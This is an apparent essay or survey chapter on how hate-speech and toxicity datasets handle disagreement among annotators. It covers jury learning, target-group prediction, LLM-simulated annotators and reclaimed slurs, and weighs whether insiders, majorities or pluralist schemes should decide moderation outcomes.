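Recruitment does not help a developer who is reusing labels that someone else collected. For this case Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed a method that lets the developer decide afterwards whose labels should count. It works in four steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each annotator in the dataset would rate a comment they have not seen. It combines information about the text, the annotator's past ratings and the groups they belong to, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will like.
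2. The developer fills twelve jury seats by description, for example six Black women and six people of any background.
3. The program randomly draws annotators who fit the seats, predicts each one's rating, and averages the twelve.
4. It repeats the draw 100 times and reports the median of the 100 averages.

Because the program uses the median, a few odd juries or badly predicted jurors hardly affect the result. The program shows how many juries reached each verdict. If 85 juries call a comment toxic and 15 don't, the developer can see that the outcome depends somewhat on who was drawn. The makeup of the juries can also vary with the topic, so that juries for posts about women's rights include more women.

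A jury with half its seats reserved for insiders has the same balance as w = 4 in the opening example. Repeated draws show how noisy that arrangement is but add no information. If a dataset has only ten insiders, all 100 juries fill their insider seats from the same ten people. The program does not fill seats from a group with too few annotators.

Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic) by five people from a pool of 17,280. The table shows how far, on average, predictions were from individual annotators' ratings.

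| Annotators | Ordinary classifier | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |

The ordinary classifier, which gives one answer for everybody, was least accurate at predicting Black annotators' labels. Jury learning nearly closed that gap. Most of the improvement came from modeling individual annotators. A version given only each annotator's group memberships had an average error of 0.81, which accounted for 0.09 of the total gain of 0.29.

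They then asked 18 moderators of online communities, mainly on Discord and Reddit, to design juries, and analysed 16 of the designs. The original annotators were 74% white, and the moderators' juries had 2.9 times their share of non-white members. On average, these juries changed 13.6% of the verdicts. Annotators had disagreed more about the comments whose verdicts changed.

It is unclear how much of the 13.6% comes from the new mix of jurors. Gordon and colleagues compared the juries with the ordinary classifier, which also makes predictions differently from jury learning, so some verdicts might have changed even with a 74% white jury. Running jury learning with the original mix would separate the two effects. The figure also counts changes in both directions. Six moderators expected their juries to rate more comments as toxic, whereas someone worried about African American English would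 want fewer false positives.

Developers can only assign jury seats by traits the dataset records. This dataset includes race but not dialect, so a developer can ask for Black jurors but not for people who speak AAE. Recording more traits would help, but a leaked record of someone's sexual orientation could harm them. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this risk and also warn that a developer could pick racist jurors, by accident or on purpose, and that a platform could blame its own decisions on the jury. They recommend publishing each jury's composition.

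*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a later model that trains about twice as fast as jury learning. It did clearly better than jury learning on a dataset about the safety of conversations, where annotators often disagreed, but only about as well on toxicity.

### Predicting whom a post targets

With jury learning, somebody has to decide which group a post concerns, and may get it wrong. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, automated that decision with a model that identifies the groups a post might harm. A second model predicts an annotator's rating from the post, the annotator's demographic details, and their answers to a short survey about their experience of the internet. The system finds annotators who belong to the target group and predicts their ratings. If these differ from the majority's,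 a moderator can review the post again.

They used the same comments and annotators as Gordon and colleagues. The table shows the average error in predicting one person's rating.

| What the model knew about the annotator | Average error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 |
| Race only | 0.88 |
| Only whether they think toxic posts are a problem | 0.87 |
| All demographic details | 0.79 |
| All survey answers | 0.79 |
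| Demographic details and survey answers | 0.69 |

Fleisig and colleagues describe an annotator's race and opinion about toxic posts as the most useful single facts for predicting ratings, but neither alone improved predictions much over using only the text. Combinations worked better, and race, that opinion and the kinds of social media a person uses were together as useful as the full set of demographic details. A project could therefore predict ratings about as well without asking about sexual orientation, but it could not then pick out gay annotators for a post about gay people.

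In predicting the average rating by members of the group a post was thought to target, the full system had an error of 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model given only the text. In-group weighting needs this kind of prediction, but the test was easier than the real task because it used ratings from the group the system had identified, even if that was the wrong group. On 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, the system identified exactly the right groups for 58% and was at least partly right for 81%. Race accounted for a third of the target groups it missed, more than any other category.

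The average in-group rating was also often a single person's rating. About 16% of the annotators in Gordon and colleagues' test data were Black. If five annotators were drawn at random from such a pool for each comment, about seven in ten of the comments with any Black annotators would have exactly one.

Reclaimed slurs are another problem for this design, because the system consults Black annotators only after predicting that a post might harm Black people. A birthday greeting that uses the n-word harms nobody if the friend is happy to receive it, so a perfect target detector might identify no target group, and the system would then not consult Black annotators. A less accurate detector that reacted to the slur would lead the system to consult them, but only by misclassifying the greeting as potentially harmful.

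### Data that nobody can reweight

All of these methods require information about who the annotators were. Many datasets lack it, including HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts in which three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. HateXplain records each annotator's label but not their race, sexuality or other characteristics.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines what happens to the disagreement in this dataset. Annotators disagreed on 950 of the test posts, and on 405 of these (42.6%) they were divided only between "hate speech" and "offensive". The researchers trained three versions of BERT to test whether using the labels differently would help. The first learned only the majority label. The second learned the split of votes, such as two-thirds hate speech and one-third offensive. The third learned to predict the labels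 of 106 annotators separately and averaged the predictions.

| | Majority label | Division of votes | Separate annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on all disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on posts disputed between hate speech and offensive | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Average confidence when wrong about those posts | 71% | 65% | 50% |

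Muhumuza and colleagues describe these as three interventions that all failed to recover accuracy at the boundary between hate speech and offensive language. The first is the ordinary method, so they tested only two corrections, and neither significantly changed accuracy there. Predicting each annotator's labels separately did make the model less confident in its mistakes, which could help a platform decide which posts a person should check.

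Accuracy is an awkward measure here because the correct answer was still the majority label. When three people split two to one, a randomly chosen member of the panel matches the majority only 67% of the time. A model that scores 60% is therefore not far below the annotators, and one that had learned the minority's view perfectly would score zero. Averaging the predictions for 106 annotators also weights them equally, which brings back much of the effect of majority vote. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing jury learning next, but HateXplain lacks the information that method requires.

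For reclaimed slurs, the boundary between "normal" and the other labels matters more than the one they studied. A Black annotator may think a post is friendly, for example, while an outsider thinks it is an insult. At least one annotator chose "normal" on each of the remaining 545 disputed posts (57.4%). The models' accuracy on these posts was about 54% to 57%, slightly lower than on the posts at the hate speech boundary.

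HateXplain also asked annotators to highlight the words that led to their choice. Pairs who chose different labels at the boundary highlighted much the same words as pairs who agreed. Muhumuza and colleagues take this as evidence that people applied different thresholds to the same content, and that carelessness was not the main cause of the disagreement. That is plausible when the choice is between hate speech and offensive language, but the evidence would be weaker for a reclaimed slur, because two people could highlight the same word when only one of them understands how the author meant it.

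Since the annotators' identities are missing, nobody can tell whether those outvoted belonged to the groups under discussion. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that projects should recruit annotators from those groups at the start. They point out that this means asking people to read abuse aimed at themselves, often for low pay. They want the work to be voluntary and properly paid, with content warnings and mental health support.

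### When a profile works like a name

Martinez's study of anti-immigrant tweets showed that a group's average poorly predicts any one member's labels. Assuming that it predicts them reliably is called the ecological fallacy, and Gordon and colleagues model individuals partly to avoid it.

Models can appear to have learned about groups when they have learned about individuals. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings of texts for qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and sentiment. They gave some versions of the model the annotator's age, gender, race and education, and others an arbitrary identification number.

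Demographic details improved predictions for annotators whose other ratings were in the training data, and annotators' ID numbers improved them much more. Neither helped noticeably for annotators the model had never seen. ID numbers could not have helped with new annotators, but demographic details should have if the model had learned how groups differ.

Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic details helped most with annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, and gave no consistent benefit for common combinations. The likely explanation is that a unique combination identifies one person. If a dataset has only one Asian woman aged 60 to 69 with a graduate degree, the model can learn how she labels without learning anything about Asian women. This problem comes from the data, so it could also affect models newer than Llama 3.

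The same thing may explain part of Fleisig and colleagues' success. In their data, more than 91% of the distinct combinations of demographic details and survey answers belonged to a single annotator, and they tested the model on new comments, not on new people. Adding identification numbers made predictions worse, but that may not rule this explanation out. They suspect that their language model was bad at using arbitrary numbers, and a description in words would not have had that problem. Such detailed profiles could also let anyone who obtained the data identify the annotators.

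*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) finds that combinations of annotators' characteristics help substantially to explain their labels, although an earlier study that used one characteristic at a time found no benefit. People's experiences may well depend on such combinations. But each added detail also brings a profile closer to identifying one person, so it is important to test whether the benefit extends to annotators the model has not seen.

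A developer who wants to weight groups may not need to predict individual annotators' labels. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) presents a model that needs only the annotator's group and the group a post is about. It predicts a label for each pair of groups, and the developer sets a weight for each prediction. For posts about Muslims, for example, the label predicted for Muslim annotators could count for half the total.

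Some pairs of annotator group and target group are rare, with only about 1% of the data, so a separate predictor for every pair would have too little to learn from. Gupta and colleagues instead give each annotator group and each target group its own component and add their outputs. With eight groups on each side, the model needs 16 components rather than 64. They report better predictions on two toxicity datasets.

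This makes good use of scarce labels but may make predictions of in-group judgements less accurate. The model learns about Black annotators partly from their labels on posts about other groups, and about posts concerning Black people partly from outsiders' labels. If Black annotators react to the n-word in a way that neither set of labels reveals, the model still needs enough of their labels on posts containing the word to learn this. The weights also apply to predictions, so the noise from having few insiders moves from the vote to the training data, where a developer is less likely to notice it.

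### Language models in place of missing annotators

The cheapest way to get more in-group labels is to have language models simulate in-group annotators, but this worked poorly when Giorgi and colleagues tried it with small models. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 downloadable models from five families. The models rated texts either without an assigned identity or as someone of a given gender, age, race or education level. The researchers compared the spread of each model's ratings with that of the real group's ratings on the same texts.

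When given no annotator profile, models that companies had tuned to follow instructions matched white annotators better than Black or Asian ones. Telling the models to answer as a Black annotator made their offensiveness ratings less similar to those of real Black annotators. Similarity fell by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to moving about 30% of the ratings one step further away on the five-point scale.

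The next table compares each group's real difference from the overall average with the change the profile produced in these models. Both are measured on a scale from 0 (not offensive) to 1 (very offensive).

| Group | Real difference from the average | Change when given the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
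| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

When given the Black profile, the models exaggerated the real difference by about half. Women's ratings hardly differed from the average, but the models rated comments as noticeably more offensive when told to answer as a woman. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce a stereotype of who takes offence. The same models without instruction tuning did not show this pattern, and giving them a profile generally brought their ratings closer to the group's.

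The real difference for Black annotators is uncertain. The ratings come from Pei and Jurgens's Reddit study, and Maurer and colleagues' reanalysis found that the study's gap for Black annotators was not statistically significant. This makes it harder to measure how much the simulated annotators exaggerate the difference, but it does not make them any better. A developer who used them for in-group weighting would probably flag more posts, perhaps including some of the harmless AAE that the weighting was meant to protect.

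Simulation does not always have that effect. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, cite an earlier study in which giving a language model a Black persona made it more sensitive to reclaimed uses of the n-word. In their own experiment, they used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, which are much older than the newest models. They gave each model the identity of an insider or an outsider and had it look for hate speech in 1,200 posts about six groups.

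With a one-line persona, Gemini was slightly more accurate as an insider than as an outsider for all six groups, but it did better with no persona. For posts about Black people, its F1 was 0.76 as a Black annotator, 0.76 as a white annotator and 0.80 with no persona. Gajewska and colleagues then gave the models detailed life stories based on Wikipedia searches. These mostly raised Gemini's scores, but its white persona now did better than its Black one on posts about Black people (0.86 against 0.81). We cannot tell from these scores whether a persona labels posts as real insiders would, because the correct answers came from Toxigen's original annotators, who had not been matched to the groups.

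In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) defend asking a language model what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, instead of telling it to answer as a woman. For each of 120 comments, they collected the ratings that at least 50 members of the relevant group had given for themselves, and treated the average as the truth. A single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels.

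Their explanation uses the same trade-off between bias and noise as the opening example. If k people or programs each guess a group's average, the expected squared error of their combined guess is:

bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

V is how much single guesses vary, and γ is how strongly their errors are correlated. Extra guesses shrink only the last term, so averaging the guesses of a hundred outsiders won't remove a misconception they share. A woman's own label is an unbiased sample of what women think, but one label is very noisy. The language model has some bias but little noise, so it is more accurate than a handful of people.

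This is a modest standard, however. If half of a group would find a comment toxic, the average of three to five members' yes-or-no answers is typically off by 22 to 29 percentage points. An equally accurate estimate could easily misjudge the majority view in a closely divided group. With more than a few in-group annotators per post, their combined labels should be more accurate than the model's.

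The groups in this test were men, women and non-binary people, and language models may have more information about them than about smaller communities. Amin and colleagues expect larger errors for rare groups and for people who belong to several groups at once. They also found that longer reasoning could make the estimates worse, because the models applied a definition of toxicity instead of predicting people's reactions.

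Amin and colleagues' most important qualification is that, in some conditions, people were still better than the models at telling how one group's views differ from another's. They separated this ability from the general skill of knowing which comments nearly everyone finds toxic, which can be enough to estimate women's average rating well. Only the ability to tell how groups differ helps with in-group weighting, because an estimate that misses the difference in effect adds another out-group label.

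These results are compatible with those of Occhipinti and colleagues, who asked models to play a member of a group and tested race as well as gender. A model can be a useful guide to a large group's average but still imitate a Black annotator poorly. Neither study tested friendly uses of slurs.

Predictions can still help a project choose which posts in-group annotators should label. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using their model to find posts that need more labels from a particular community, and warn against using it to replace that community's annotators. A project with 1,000 posts and enough money for 2,000 in-group labels could buy two for every post, or ten for each of the 200 posts on which the predicted in-group view differs most from the majority's. Ten labels per post instead of two would cut the random error on those 200 posts by more than half. The other 800 would have no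 in-group labels, so any reclaimed slur among them that the model wrongly treated as an ordinary insult would keep the outsiders' label.

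## Whose judgement should decide when groups disagree?

Members of a targeted group have a strong claim to be believed about what a post means, because they are more likely to know the dialect and customs behind it. But they have a weaker claim to decide alone whether a platform should remove it, since removal also affects other people and group members sometimes disagree about it. Some people would count every annotator equally or apply one public rule to everyone, while others would not settle on a single verdict.

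### The people who bear the harm

Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons for asking members of the group that a statement might demean. They would be most affected by it, and they probably have the most relevant experience of the harms the group faces. The people most affected are usually also those with the most relevant experience, but not always. Someone who has just come out may find a slur painful without realising that the friends who used it were joking. A straight sociologist who has spent years among drag performers may understand the joke without being hurt by the slur.

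The argument from harm is strongest when both kinds of moderation mistake harm the same group. If a platform leaves up a hostile slur, gay users have to read it, and if it removes a friendly one, they lose a way of talking to each other. An outsider who votes to remove a post usually risks neither harm. The Oversight Board points out that in countries that penalise LGBTQIA+ people's expression, social media is often one of the only places where they can speak freely.

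But slurs also hurt people outside the group. Bullies use the f-slur against straight boys, and the white mother of a Black child may dread hearing the n-word. If being hurt gives people a say, these outsiders should have one too. A defender of the group's authority could reply that the f-slur hurts a straight boy only because it draws on contempt for gay people. That is a reason to give gay people a larger say, but not the only one.

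A friendly use can also hurt other members of the group. In the Pew survey, many older Black adults said it is never acceptable for a Black person to use the n-word. Someone who heard it from a hostile crowd as a child may flinch when they read it in a birthday greeting. The argument from harm applies to this reader as well as to the two friends, so it can't settle the disagreement without some way to compare how much each side would be harmed.

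In *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance*, Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022) divide the people a message can affect into its author, those who receive it, those who merely come across it, and those it targets by naming or implying them. One of their examples is a tweet by the drag queen Darienne Lake, who was "so proud of this b-word" for appearing on *American Idol*. Someone who comes across the tweet may take the word for an insult, and women, whom the word usually targets, may dislike it even as praise. Díaz and colleagues say it is unclear how a platform should weigh the effects on these two groups against each other.

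They do reject the idea that a platform should tolerate any exchange to which both sides consent, since two homophobes who enjoy trading slurs about gay people also consent. Their condition for allowing offensive language is "the verifiable absence of harm". Few public posts could meet it, because nobody can check how every reader reacted. They also present it as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, so it does not tell a moderator what to do with a post that does some harm and some good, as most disputed posts do.

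### What insiders know

According to standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers developed, people in a subordinate social position can know things about society that others tend to miss. In *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, Toole (2023) gives the example of a contractor who has to make a city block accessible. The contractor is the trained expert, but a person with a disability has probably noticed obstacles that the contractor has not.

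Toole separates two advantages that other philosophers often treat as one. The first comes from social position, because people who face prejudice see more of it and have more reason to pay attention to it. The second comes from a standpoint, a critical understanding that people reach by examining such experiences together. Toole compares this to an expert's training. Facing prejudice guarantees neither advantage, and outsiders can achieve a standpoint if they make the effort.

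In *That's Above My Paygrade*, Tilton (2024) also argues that socially dominant people can learn to understand oppression they do not experience. Tilton agrees that women are usually better informants about whether a philosophy department is sexist, but argues that believing outsiders can never understand gives them an excuse to stay ignorant and silent. By this reasoning, a white moderator who passes every post about race to a Black colleague may be avoiding judgements he could learn to make himself.

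Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, apply standpoint theory to hate speech labels. They argue that majority vote can discard the judgement of the few annotators who best understand an attack. Recruiting more people from the same group may not help, because they may never have had the chance to develop that understanding. The developer may then wrongly believe the problem is solved. Their view fits Sap and colleagues' finding that annotators' beliefs about racism predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts much better than their race did.

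Understanding African American English (AAE) takes a more ordinary kind of knowledge, which is fluency in the dialect. Someone who grew up with it knows that "his ass" can mean "him" without having reflected on power, just as a British speaker knows that "quite good" can be faint praise. Some Black annotators lack this fluency and some non-Black annotators have it, so a project that needs help with AAE would do better to test annotators' knowledge of the dialect than to ask their race.

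Fluency in a group's language may not be enough to judge its friendly insults. Díaz and colleagues describe "mock impoliteness" among drag queens, who trade insults that are affectionate in that setting. An outsider who gets the joke could still miss that it is partly meant to help queer people build a thick skin against real abuse. Díaz and colleagues also warn that someone new to the drag community may mistake the insults for malice, so an in-group annotator can get them wrong too.

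Insiders' knowledge also matters for recognising harm. Many toxicity datasets define a toxic comment as one likely to make people leave a discussion. Díaz and colleagues point out that people who often face abuse may put up with more of it before they leave. A developer who judges harm by whether people leave could therefore underestimate the harm a remark does to people who are used to abuse.

### Why meaning and removal are different questions

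If every drag performer who reads Lake's tweet thinks it is affectionate, that is good evidence of what it meant, and Lake could confirm it. But nobody can check a judgement about removal in the same way. Comparing it with other performers' judgements would assume that performers should decide, which is the point in dispute.

Whether a platform should remove mock insults also depends on facts that drag performers are no better placed to know than anyone else. Díaz and colleagues raise the possibility that people who misunderstand mock insults will come to see slurs as normal. Finding out whether this happens to straight teenagers would require studying them. The performers do know what they would lose if a platform banned their way of joking, but that loss is only one of the things the platform has to weigh.

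A Black person who thinks that only Black people should use the n-word may still not want software to report every outsider who does. This may be why the Black annotators in the study by Chance and colleagues agreed no more often than expected at random on whether to report n-word posts that they thought an outsider had written.

For threats and coded attacks, the question of what a phrase means is harder to separate from the question of whether to remove it. If Black annotators recognise a phrase as a threat and others take it for small talk, explaining the phrase to a moderator will usually settle whether to remove it, because almost any policy forbids threats. Deferring to insiders about meaning can therefore decide the outcome without giving them a special right to decide on removal. This happens less often with reclaimed slurs, where people who agree that a greeting is affectionate may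 still disagree about whether it belongs on a public page.

### Counting everyone equally

Most of the datasets described so far give every annotator's label equal weight, usually without arguing for it. The best argument is impartiality, since a platform open to everyone should not rank its users' opinions by race or sexuality. If gay annotators had the final say on the f-slur, white annotators could ask for the final say on "cracker", and Christians on jokes about Christianity.

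Standpoint theorists can answer that the advantage they describe comes from having less power, so not every group has it. But a company that relied on this answer would need an official view of which groups are oppressed in every country where it operates. The five cases the Oversight Board decided in June 2026 included a caste slur in India and a word in Ecuador tied to both ethnicity and class. Moderators elsewhere may know little about either hierarchy.

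Supporters of a single public rule can also argue that it is predictable. People can read the rule before they post and complain if the company ignores it, whereas a panel's verdict depends on who is on it. Members of a targeted group often disagree about reclaimed slurs, so two in-group panels could easily reach opposite verdicts on the same post.

A public rule is less predictable in practice than it looks. Meta publishes one policy on slurs, but the Oversight Board notes that the company keeps separate lists for different markets. The moderators reached different verdicts on the Arabic post even though they were all fluent in Arabic and were applying the same exceptions.

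The main objection to counting every annotator's vote equally is that a majority of outsiders is not neutral. Equal voting gives more influence to groups with more annotators, even when the decision affects them less. People who never use a word lose little if a platform bans it. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues that majority vote typically defaults to a Western, white and male perspective. It also argues that the usual measures of agreement make this worse, because a project can raise its score by dropping annotators who dissent.

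Part of this criticism is too sweeping. Nearly half of the annotators for the Founta dataset came from Venezuela, and the average differences between racial groups' labels are mostly small. A developer who sees a low agreement score also doesn't have to drop the dissenters, and can instead find out why they dissented. But the argument against counting every annotator's judgement equally does not depend on who makes up the majority, because a majority of Black heterosexual annotators could be equally careless about a word that matters mainly to gay men.

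Majority vote can also protect a targeted group by overruling annotators who see nothing wrong with racist posts. Fazelpour and Fleisher accept that not every minority opinion should be kept, and object only when developers suppress disagreement that is relevant to the task. Someone then has to decide which disagreement is relevant, and supporters of counting every annotator's vote equally can fairly say that they wanted to avoid giving anyone that power.

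### Keeping more than one answer

Pluralists doubt that a disputed post needs one correct label. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), cited by Muhumuza and colleagues, use the term "pluralistic alignment" for the task of making AI reflect the range of values people hold, not just the view of the majority. Chance and colleagues describe three approaches. A system can present a range of reasonable judgements, follow the norms of a particular community, or match the distribution of opinion in a population.

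Matching the distribution of people's judgements makes sense for a chatbot that answers many people's questions, but it is a strange way to moderate. If 30% of people would remove a greeting, a system that matched this split would delete three of every ten identical greetings at random. Presenting a range of views avoids this but leaves the decision to the reader.

Disagreement among annotators can be useful in training even when the finished system gives one answer. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compared five ways of handling conflicting ratings when training a language model. Keeping every rating reduced the toxicity of the model's replies by about 53% more than majority vote did. Using only unanimous ratings worked worst, and picking one annotator's rating at random worked almost as well as majority vote.

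Keeping every rating also gives a model more examples to learn from, which may explain some of the gain. Lower toxicity is a limited measure of success because a model could achieve it by avoiding reclaimed words and AAE, which would not help the people who use them. The experiment is a reason to keep every rating, but it does not show that a pluralist system treats minority speech more fairly.

A moderation system must still decide what to do with each post, and putting it behind a warning, showing it to fewer people or sending it to a human reviewer are all decisions too. If the rule is to remove a post when 60% of annotators object, whoever chose 60% has decided the close cases. They have also decided whose objections count, so the rule doesn't avoid the question of which group to defer to.

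Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest a better use for the disagreement, as evidence about how far to trust a verdict. A person similarly becomes less sure of a sum when someone careful gets a different answer. They would also ask annotators for reasons and let them respond to each other. Two people may both label the birthday greeting offensive, one because she thinks it insults the friend and the other because he thinks nobody should use the word. Explaining the usage may change her mind, but he already understands it. Discussion takes time, though, and a lone Black annotator might find it harder to dissent in front of nine colleagues than on a form.

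Letting each community set its own norms leaves many decisions to people who know its customs. But every community has internal disputes, and its moderators must then decide whose judgement counts. Some communities would also choose norms that harm others. Díaz and colleagues want scrutiny of any community that promotes racism or homophobia, so even local norms need limits enforced from outside the community.

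Platforms can also leave the decision to each user, through settings that control what they see. Chance and colleagues warn that such settings can break up shared norms and shift the work of moderation from companies to users. However, their study opens with a passage in which Jabari Asim, a critic of friendly uses of the n-word, treats the conflict over it as a matter of individual conscience. A Black person can think that other Black people should give up a word without wanting a platform to make them.

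### Who speaks for the group?

Anyone who defers to a group has to decide who belongs to it and which members to ask. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Táíwò warns of elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members control its political agenda and resources. A journalist once offered him a story that she felt unable to write because she did not know what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he was a professor and had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. He writes that if he had grown up there, they probably would not have been on the phone.

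Annotators are selected through similar filters. Chance and colleagues recruited through networks of people who work on AI, so a company that treated their six Black annotators as representative of Black users would make Helen's mistake. Crowdwork sites reach a wider group but still miss people without internet access, and Táíwò notes that those most affected by injustice are disproportionately likely to lack it.

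Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend partnerships with community leaders, experts and advocacy groups. Such people are more likely to have the critical understanding that standpoint theorists value, but they are also more likely to be educated, well connected and used to speaking for others. A developer may therefore have to choose between people who have thought hard about a slur and people who resemble its ordinary users. Standpoint theory supports choosing the first group, but it does not establish that the second group would agree with them.

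Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but objects to habitual deference. Like Tilton, he thinks it can give people who defer an excuse to avoid responsibility. He proposes instead building institutions that give people more power to find things out. For example, residents of Flint, Michigan, who noticed that their tap water was discoloured and smelled bad worked with scientists to test it, and showed that officials had misreported the amount of lead.

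A comparable project in moderation would let AAE speakers or drag performers test a platform's classifier on their own posts and publish how often it was wrong. They could show that it had flagged "I saw his ass yesterday" without agreeing on a definition of offensiveness. The Oversight Board has moved partway towards this by asking Meta to seek regular advice from targeted minorities in each country and to publish the criteria for its lists of slurs. Meta would still choose whom to ask for advice, but publishing the criteria would let other people object.

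Some posts concern more than one group. In Lake's tweet, a drag queen uses a word that mainly targets women. Drag performers may know best what Lake meant, but the word can hurt women who hate it. Chance and colleagues had people label 300 posts, 25 of which contained at least two of the study's three slurs. Annotators judged the slur derogatory in 75.1% of their answers about these 25 posts, compared with 58.5% overall.

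One post adapted lyrics from "Self", a song by the rapper Noname. It contains both the b-word and the n-word, and one line describes the average Black father as a crack addict. Chance and colleagues gave it to the women who labelled b-word posts, and no more than 38% of them wanted it reported if its author was a woman. They may have been right, since the post was based on a song, but they had not been chosen to judge what it said about Black men.

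A company could let any affected group veto a post, but then posts that mentioned more groups would be more likely to be removed, whatever they said about those groups. If approval from one group were enough, women could approve a post that demeaned Black men. A panel with members of both groups seems better, though it would need a way to settle its own disagreements. Black women might be the only people on it who knew both sides from experience.

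### The burden on annotators

In-group annotators have to read abuse aimed at people like themselves. In the study by Chance and colleagues, each person judged 100 posts, answering six required questions per post, for a $45 gift card, or 7.5 cents per answer. The researchers gave them about two weeks, encouraged breaks and let anyone withdraw. Most people who filled in the screening survey still never completed the task, although the researchers do not report how many of them found it distressing.

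Under the argument from harm, people have a stronger claim to judge a word the more it hurts them, but judging it is also harder on them. If the people it hurts most stay away, a panel chosen because its members bear the harm will be made up of people who bear less of it.

Díaz and colleagues also say that companies that repeatedly seek out workers from marginalised groups need to protect those workers' privacy. For example, a record of who is qualified to judge queer slang is also a list of people who are probably queer.

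A project can reduce the burden on in-group annotators by sending them only the posts where their knowledge is likely to change the label. Outsiders can recognise crude abuse without help, and Tilton's argument suggests that they should learn to recognise more. But the African American raters in Goyal and colleagues' study were more likely than the control pool to see a comment as a threat, so a project that never showed insiders the cases that seem obvious might miss some of the worst ones.

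### A birthday greeting and an ordinary remark

Suppose 100 annotators, 20 of them Black, judge two posts by a Black author: the birthday greeting that uses the n-word, and "I saw his ass yesterday." In this invented example, 14 of the 20 Black annotators and 32 of the 80 others would leave the greeting up. For the second post, 18 of the Black annotators and 48 of the others would do so.

| Approach | Birthday greeting | "I saw his ass yesterday" |
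|---|---|---|
| The targeted group decides | Stays, by 14 votes to 6, though the word may hurt some of the six | Stays, by 18 votes to 2, though the remark targets nobody |
| Insiders explain the meaning | Affectionate, which does not settle whether it should stay | Means "I saw him yesterday", which leaves little reason to remove it |
| Everyone counts equally | Goes, by 54 votes to 46 | Stays, by 66 votes to 34 |
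| One public rule | Goes under a ban on the word, but may stay under Meta's exception if the intention is clear | Goes under a ban on swearing, but stays under a ban on insults |
| No single verdict | Stays in a forum that accepts the word; elsewhere someone must set a threshold | Stays in most forums, with 34 objections on record |

All the approaches can leave the remark up, and only a rule against swearing would remove it. Some of the annotators behind the 34 objections may dislike swearing, which is a difference of taste. Others may have misread the remark as a crude comment about someone's body, and a pluralist who kept their labels as a separate point of view would be preserving that mistake.

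Annotators may have misunderstood the greeting too. Suppose that 30 of the 48 outsiders who would remove it took it for an insult and change their minds when someone explains the usage. The vote becomes 76 to 24 for leaving it up, so counting every vote equally now gives the same result as deferring to Black annotators. A project could therefore get much of the benefit of deference by letting insiders explain a post before everyone votes.

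If the six Black annotators already knew that the greeting was affectionate, explaining it would not change their minds. Their experience of the word may be as long and as painful as that of the 14 who would leave it up, so neither harm nor knowledge gives a clear reason to prefer one side. The decision may then depend on where the greeting appears. Removing it from a message between the two friends would interfere with their conversation and spare almost nobody. On a public page that many strangers read, the six have a better case for adding a warning or limiting the audience, and people outside the group can help judge that case.
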